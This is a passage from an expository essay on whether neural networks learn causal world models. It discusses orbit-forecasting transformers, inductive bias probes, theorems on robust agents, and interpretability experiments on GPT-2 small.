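Here m₁ and m₂ are the two masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. Newton's law also covers cases that Kepler's ellipses do not, such as how the planets would move if the sun suddenly lost half its mass. A network that forecasts orbits accurately might have learned something like Newton's law, something like Kepler's ellipses, or neither.

### Accurate orbits, wrong forces

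In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) simulated ten million solar systems with up to ten planets each. They varied the masses and the size and shape of the orbits, and ignored the planets' pull on one another. They then trained a transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, to predict each position from the earlier ones. On new solar systems, its predictions accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation in position. For predictions one step ahead, its mean squared error was about 6,000 times smaller than that of repeating the planet's last position.

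Next, they fine-tuned the network, which means they trained it further, to predict forces. They supplied the true force at 1% of the positions in our solar system and had the network predict the rest. A network that already computed forces to forecast orbits should have needed few examples, but its predictions were poor. A much simpler method did well with equally few. It received the true positions, velocities and masses, and predicted each force from the known forces in the two most similar examples.

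In a larger test, the researchers fine-tuned the network to predict the strength of the force in thousands of solar systems. They then analyzed five samples of its predictions with symbolic regression, which searches for a short formula that fits a set of numbers.

| Source | Formula for the force, up to a constant factor |
|---|---|
| Newton's law | m₁·m₂ / r² |
| Sample 1 | (sin(1/sin(r − 0.24)) + 1.45) / (1/r + m₂) |
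| Sample 2 | cos(cos(2.19·m₁)) |
| Sample 3 | cos(sin(0.48/m₁)) |
| Sample 4 | sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁) |
| Sample 5 | cos(cos(exp(m₂))) |

Three of the five formulas don't include the distance. When the researchers ran the same search on the simpler method's predictions, it found Newton's law every time.

Vafa and colleagues conclude that the network behaves as if it had a different law for each sample. But each sample is 1,000 points drawn at random from the same test set, so the formulas may differ only because no short formula fits the network's predictions.

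The task was also harder than it looks because a planet's positions reveal almost nothing about its mass, which the force depends on. A heavy planet and a light one follow almost the same path around the same sun. Two other tests avoid this problem. In the test on our own solar system, the researchers removed the masses by scaling the forces so that the largest in each orbit was 1. They also trained a network on pairs of bodies with similar masses, whose movements around their common centre reveal both masses. The formula recovered from that network, m₁ / exp(r), was also wrong. The missing masses therefore make the network look worse in the table, but they don't explain its failure.

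Three large language models from 2025 (o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) also made mostly poor predictions on a small version of the task, although Newton's law must have appeared many times in their training text. Each model received 450 positions from an orbit and the force at ten of them, without being told that these ten values were forces.

### How the inductive bias probe works

Force is only one of many quantities that someone could calculate from Newton's laws. For a more general test, Vafa and colleagues examined the network's inductive bias, meaning the kind of rule it tends to learn when a few examples fit many possible rules. For orbits, their "inductive bias probe" works as follows:

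1. The tester specifies the state that should matter. Under Newton's laws, this consists of the relative positions, relative velocities and masses.
2. A program creates 100 small data sets of 100 examples each. In each data set, the answers are a different random linear function of the state.
3. The tester fine-tunes a separate copy of the network on each data set.
4. All 100 copies make predictions for the same new orbits.
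5. For each pair of orbits, the tester measures how similar the predictions are across the copies, then compares the result with that of an "oracle", a simple model that receives the true state.

If the network generalises according to the state, it should give similar predictions for the same pairs of orbits as the oracle does. Instead, it often gave similar predictions for orbits in very different states and different predictions for orbits in nearly the same state.

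The researchers also applied the probe to the board game Othello. They trained networks on 20 million games, each written as a list of moves, so the networks never received the board itself. The state is the arrangement of tiles on the board, and each small data set assigns every board a random 0 or 1. Two scores summarise the results:

respecting state = P(same prediction | same board)

distinguishing state = 1 − P(same prediction | different boards)

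After rescaling, a score of 0 is no better than an uninformative model's and 1 is perfect. The trained transformer's most probable next move was legal more than 99% of the time, but the transformer scored only 0.70 and 0.62 on the probe. A transformer with no training on Othello games scored 0.71 and 0.84, so by this measure the training had not helped.

Learning from games did help with practical tasks. After further training to judge which colour had more tiles, the network that had learned from games was right 95.6% of the time, compared with 75.4% for the other. A poor score on the probe therefore doesn't mean a network has learned nothing useful about the board. Vafa and colleagues found that the networks tended to treat two different boards alike if both allowed the same legal moves. Training on legal moves does little to make a network distinguish such boards.

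The probe can only test for a state that someone has specified in advance. It can show that a network does not generalise according to Newton's laws, but it cannot by itself identify the rule the network uses instead.

### Accurate routes from a faulty map

Vafa and other colleagues had found a similar gap in street navigation a year earlier, in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024). They trained transformers on directions for New York taxi rides, then asked them for routes between pairs of places that had not appeared together in training. The routes were usually valid, but when the researchers reconstructed a street map from them, it contained streets that do not exist.

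One of their tests compares different routes that lead to the same intersection. The same onward journeys should be possible whichever route the driver took. A network trained on random journeys passed this test every time when the researchers compared only the next turn. Comparing longer continuations revealed a fault that the single-turn check had missed, and the network's score fell to 50%.

The researchers also exposed it by replacing some of a network's turns with other legal ones. After these detours, networks that had given good routes often failed to reach the destination. When the researchers forced moves in Othello in the same way, a network trained on artificial games continued to play almost perfectly, while one trained on championship games failed immediately. Champions avoid bad moves, so their games cover a narrower range of positions, and the network trained on them had probably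 seen few positions like those that followed a forced bad move.

### Training choices that lead to Kepler or to Newton

In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues at Stanford (2026) identify three obstacles that kept the orbit network from learning about forces. The first was the way the network received positions. Vafa's team had divided each coordinate into 7,000 intervals and given each interval its own symbol. At the start of training, the network's representations of neighbouring intervals were no more alike than those of distant ones. Even after training, a linear formula could recover only about 86% of the variation in the coordinates from these representations. A network can hardly compute a force that depends on distance if it does not represent distance accurately.

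Using fewer symbols or more data improved the representation in simpler experiments. Another solution is to give the network the coordinates as ordinary numbers, but then small errors grew over a long forecast until the planet fell into the sun or flew away. Adding random noise to past positions during training taught the network to correct such errors. With a suitable amount of noise, ordinary numbers gave more accurate forecasts than symbols for every amount of training data.

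Even then, a network that could use 100 past positions represented the force only approximately. The remaining obstacle was the length of its memory. Over a short time step Δt, Newton's laws give

next position ≈ 2 × current − previous − G·M·Δt² × current / r³

where the positions are relative to the sun and M is the sun's mass. Take a circular orbit of radius 1 with G·M = 1 and Δt = 0.2. If the planet was at (0.980, −0.199) and is now at (1, 0), the formula puts it next at (0.980, 0.199), which is correct to three decimal places. Two positions are therefore enough. A network that receives many more can fit an ellipse to them and continue the curve without calculating a force.

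Liu and colleagues tested this with linear probes, which are linear formulas that estimate a quantity from the numbers inside a network. The table gives R², the share of the variation in each quantity that the best probe recovered.

| Past positions available to the network | Force | Shape of the ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 | about 0.9 | 0.998 |

The network contained an almost exact representation of the force when its memory was short, and of the ellipse when its memory was long. But the networks with longer memories made better forecasts because, as Liu and colleagues explain, fitting a curve to many points is less sensitive to noise than calculating from the last two. Pushing the network towards Newton's law therefore made its forecasts less accurate, which is the kind of loss that Cristianini expected from a return to explicit models.

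These experiments are simpler than the original ones, since every planet orbits a sun of the same mass. If the sun's mass varied, as in Vafa's data, two positions would not be enough to predict the next one, because a third is needed to determine how strongly the sun bends the path. The probes show only that the network contains information about the force, not that it uses this information to make forecasts. Liu and colleagues speculate that a Newtonian network would cope better with unfamiliar situations, but they don't test this.

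They also limited the network's memory to two positions because they knew what form Newton's laws take. Someone studying an unknown process would not know which restriction to impose or which quantity to look for inside the network.

### A theorem about agents that withstand every shift

A network may also have to represent causes because its task demands it. Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, prove that any agent that performs well under a large enough range of changes must have learned an approximate causal model of its environment. An agent here is anything that makes decisions to obtain a high score, so the term includes a classifier. Its regret, δ, is the difference between the best possible expected score and its own. The theorem makes these main assumptions:

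- The agent has low regret after interventions on any of the variables in the environment, including those it cannot observe, and after random mixtures of such interventions.
- It knows which change has occurred.
- The best decision depends on the state of the environment.
- The decision doesn't affect the variables that determine the score. A weather forecast meets this condition, but most medical treatments do not.
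- The environment is not one of the rare cases in which effects balance so exactly that they never influence the best decision.

If the regret is zero, someone who knows the scoring rule can work out the causal model from the agent's decisions. This model includes every variable that affects the score, with all the arrows and probabilities. If the regret is small, the errors in the recovered probabilities are at most roughly proportional to δ, and the weakest arrows may be missing.

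The proof uses the points at which the agent changes its mind. Suppose an agent has to decide whether to carry an umbrella without looking outside. Carrying it costs 1 point, and getting caught in the rain without it costs 4, so the agent should carry it if the chance of rain is above 1/4. We tell the agent that someone will set the household barometer from the first section to 995 with probability q, and will otherwise make sure that the weather is dry. The chance of rain is then

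q × P(R | do(B = 995))

We now vary q. An agent with zero regret starts carrying the umbrella when q reaches about 0.91, so the unknown probability must be 0.25 / 0.91, or about 0.275. Setting the barometer to 1015 gives the same result, which shows that the needle has no effect on rain.

Next, we replace the barometer with the weather system. If someone brings the system in with probability q, the agent switches at about q = 0.31, so the chance of rain with the system present is 0.25 / 0.31, or about 0.8. Without the system, rain is too unlikely to justify an umbrella, so we mix removing the system, with probability q, with guaranteed rain. The agent then switches at about q = 0.83, which implies a 0.1 chance of rain without the system. The difference between 0.8 and 0.1 shows that the weather system affects rain. We recovered this part of the causal model from the agent's choices alone.

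An agent that had learned only that a low needle goes with rain would fail this test. It would infer an 80% chance of rain from a needle pushed to 995 and start carrying the umbrella at q = 0.31, far too early.

### The extension to agents that act

The 2024 theorem excludes a robot whose actions change its surroundings. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) covers such agents under different assumptions. The environment has a finite number of states, and the agent can observe them fully and get from any state to any other. The probability P that action a leads from state s to state s′ doesn't change over time. The agent can pursue any goal that consists of up to n successive steps, and its chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance.

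An observer can then estimate every P from the agent's choices, with an error of at most

√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

For P = 0.5 and δ = 0.1, the limit is 0.25 for goals of 10 steps, 0.07 for 100 steps and 0.02 for 1,000. Agents that can carry out longer plans must therefore have learned more accurate models, although those models may still be inaccurate for rare events.

The proof again relies on choices between two options. For example, an observer could let a robot choose whether it succeeds when a door opens at most k times in n attempts or when the door opens more than k times. The robot's choice shows which result is more likely, and the value of k at which its choice changes gives an estimate of the chance that the door opens.

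Richens and colleagues also prove that nobody can recover such a model from an agent that is only good at achieving immediate results. Such an agent needs to know which action is better, but not by how much. A later paper, *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026), extends the 2025 result to agents that see only part of their environment, agents that choose partly at random, and less general agents.

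### Why the orbit results and the theorems can both be true

The orbit network never had to meet the conditions of the 2024 theorem. In all its training and test data, planets moved around an unchanging sun. No comet hit a planet and no sun lost mass, so a rule that described ordinary orbits was enough. Nearly zero error on such data therefore doesn't show that the network would have low regret after interventions.

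The two groups also use "world model" in different senses. In the 2025 theorem, it means the probabilities of moving from one state to the next. By that definition, the orbit network has an excellent world model, because it is best at predicting the next position. Vafa's team wanted to know whether the network organises its predictions around Newton's variables and can use them for a new task. The theorems don't guarantee this. They show that an observer could extract certain information from an agent's behaviour, but the agent might store that information as a huge table instead of a short law.

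The Othello results are consistent with the theorems, since the network trained on more varied games handled forced moves better. But the results don't confirm the theorems, because neither network had to handle every possible intervention. Predictors such as the pneumonia networks have had to handle far fewer changes than the theorems require.

### Changing the numbers inside a network

If we can't assume that a network has learned the right causal model, we may want to inspect how it reaches its answers. Researchers do this by studying its activations, the intermediate numbers it computes between input and output. They use linear probes to find out what information the activations contain. To test whether the network uses that information, they change the activations and observe the effect on the output.

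In a well-known example that Richens and Everitt describe, Kenneth Li and colleagues found a representation of the board in the activations of a language model trained on Othello moves. When Li and colleagues altered this representation, the network's predicted moves changed to fit the altered board, even for boards unlike any in the training data. The network therefore used the representation to predict moves. This is compatible with the poor scores on the inductive bias probe, because the probe tests how a network generalises when trained for a new task.

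In May 2026 Caleb Munigety, an independent researcher, combined several such methods in *From Correlation to Cause*, a five-stage study of GPT-2 small, an early language model with 124 million weights. Munigety gave the model sentences such as "When Anna and Tom went to the office, Tom gave a book to", which should continue with "Anna". Munigety stated hypotheses in advance, found candidate features, intervened on them, tested the results on different sentences, and tried the features as warning signals.

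The intact model always preferred the correct name. On average, the logarithm of the correct name's probability was 3.73 higher than that of the wrong one, which makes the correct name about 42 times as likely. To find the parts of the network responsible, Munigety used activation patching:

1. Run the network on one sentence and save its activations.
2. Run it on a second sentence that differs only in the names.
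3. During the second run, replace one activation with the saved value.
4. Measure how far the output moves towards the result of the first run, where 0 means no movement and 1 means all the way.

GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads, components that copy information from one word's position to another's. Replacing the output of just one head, in the tenth of the network's twelve layers, gave a score of 1.02, which was enough to switch its answer. Two other heads scored 0.32 and 0.11, and one scored −0.54, meaning that it pushed the answer the other way. Earlier researchers had identified the same heads, and the results hardly changed when Munigety reworded the sentences.

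### When a feature matches a concept but barely affects the answer

A head handles many kinds of information at once, so Munigety also looked for more specific features. He trained a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites an activation as a sum of a few features from a much larger set. For each of the 16 names in the sentences, he found at least one feature that was strongly active when that name was the correct answer and weak or inactive when it was the wrong one.

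The selectivity of such a feature is only a correlation, like the one between the barometer and rain. To measure a feature's causal effect, Munigety removed its contribution from the activation and recorded how much the network's preference for the correct name fell. The average fall for the ten most selective features was about 0.7 on the logarithmic scale, which roughly halves the odds in favour of the correct name, from 42 to 1 to about 21 to 1. At those odds, the network still usually gives the right answer. With 15 features removed at once, it was still correct on 98.4% of the sentences. The features contributed to the answer, but the network had other ways to reach it.

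The table compares selectivity with causal effect for six of the ten features. Selectivity is the feature's average activity when its name is the correct answer, divided by its activity when the name is the wrong one.

| Name | Selectivity | Fall in preference after removal |
|---|---|---|
| Sid | 321.5 | 0.34 |
| Eve | 165.2 | 0.30 |
| Adam | 80.2 | 0.52 |
| Jane | 18.8 | 1.16 |
| Mary | 8.8 | 0.97 |
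| Dan | 5.3 | 0.41 |

Across all ten features, the correlation between the two measures is −0.56. Munigety concludes that the most selective features tend to have smaller effects. But with only ten features, a correlation at least this strong would appear by chance about 9% of the time. The least selective feature, Dan's, also had one of the smallest effects. The figures are better evidence that high selectivity does not guarantee a large effect than that it predicts a small one.

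When Munigety reworded the sentences, the features remained almost as active as before, but removing them had less effect. The average fall was 0.42, compared with 0.89 for the original wording in the same experiment. The paper also reports an average of 0.67 for the original wording, so it is uncertain how much the effect weakened. The features still detected perfectly whether a name was the correct answer (AUC 1.00), so a feature can be a reliable warning signal even when it is a poor means of changing the network's behaviour.

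### Can interpretability restore the lost transparency?

These methods recover some of it. Patching can show that a component affects an answer, which is stronger evidence than finding that the component is active at the same time. But the 15 name features accounted for only 31% of the variation in the activations that Munigety studied. The full set of 1,024 features accounted for nearly all of it, though most of them have no known meaning. A person still cannot read and check the whole calculation, even for one simple task in a small model. Munigety considers partial causal effects typical of language models, but a single task cannot establish that.

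In a newer method, one model describes an activation in words, and another tries to reconstruct the activation from the description. Munigety reports that Kit Fraser-Taliente and colleagues applied this to Anthropic's Claude models and recovered 60% to 80% of the variation in the activations. The descriptions contained false claims about the text the model had read, and further training did not make these less frequent. The descriptions are easier to read than a list of features, but someone still has to check them by intervening on the network.

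### Causes of an answer and causes of an event

Even a perfect account of what causes a network's output would not explain what causes the event it predicts. Activation patching estimates the effect of an intervention inside the network, not the effect of treating a patient at home or in hospital.

Suppose researchers had found a feature for asthma in one of the 1990s pneumonia networks, and that increasing it lowered the predicted risk of death. They would have correctly identified a cause of the low score, which would have confirmed their suspicion about the network and shown them where to correct it. But they would not have shown that asthma protects patients. Concluding that it does would be the same mistake people make when they read SHAP values as effects.

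Similarly, changing an orbit network's internal representation of an ellipse might change its forecast, although the shape of an ellipse does not pull on a planet. A correct causal account of the network would then describe a rule like Kepler's, not the force that Newton identified.

Richens and Everitt suggest that their theorem could connect the two kinds of cause. If an agent copes with every relevant intervention, people can extract a readable causal model of the world from its decisions. They mention AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures accurately but has not improved scientists' understanding of how proteins fold. A sufficiently robust system might provide that understanding as well as the predictions.

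First, though, someone has to establish that the system is robust, and accuracy on familiar cases is not enough to show this. For the pneumonia networks, researchers would have needed outcomes for similar patients treated at home. The first data set had none, and researchers could not have obtained them by examining the network more closely.
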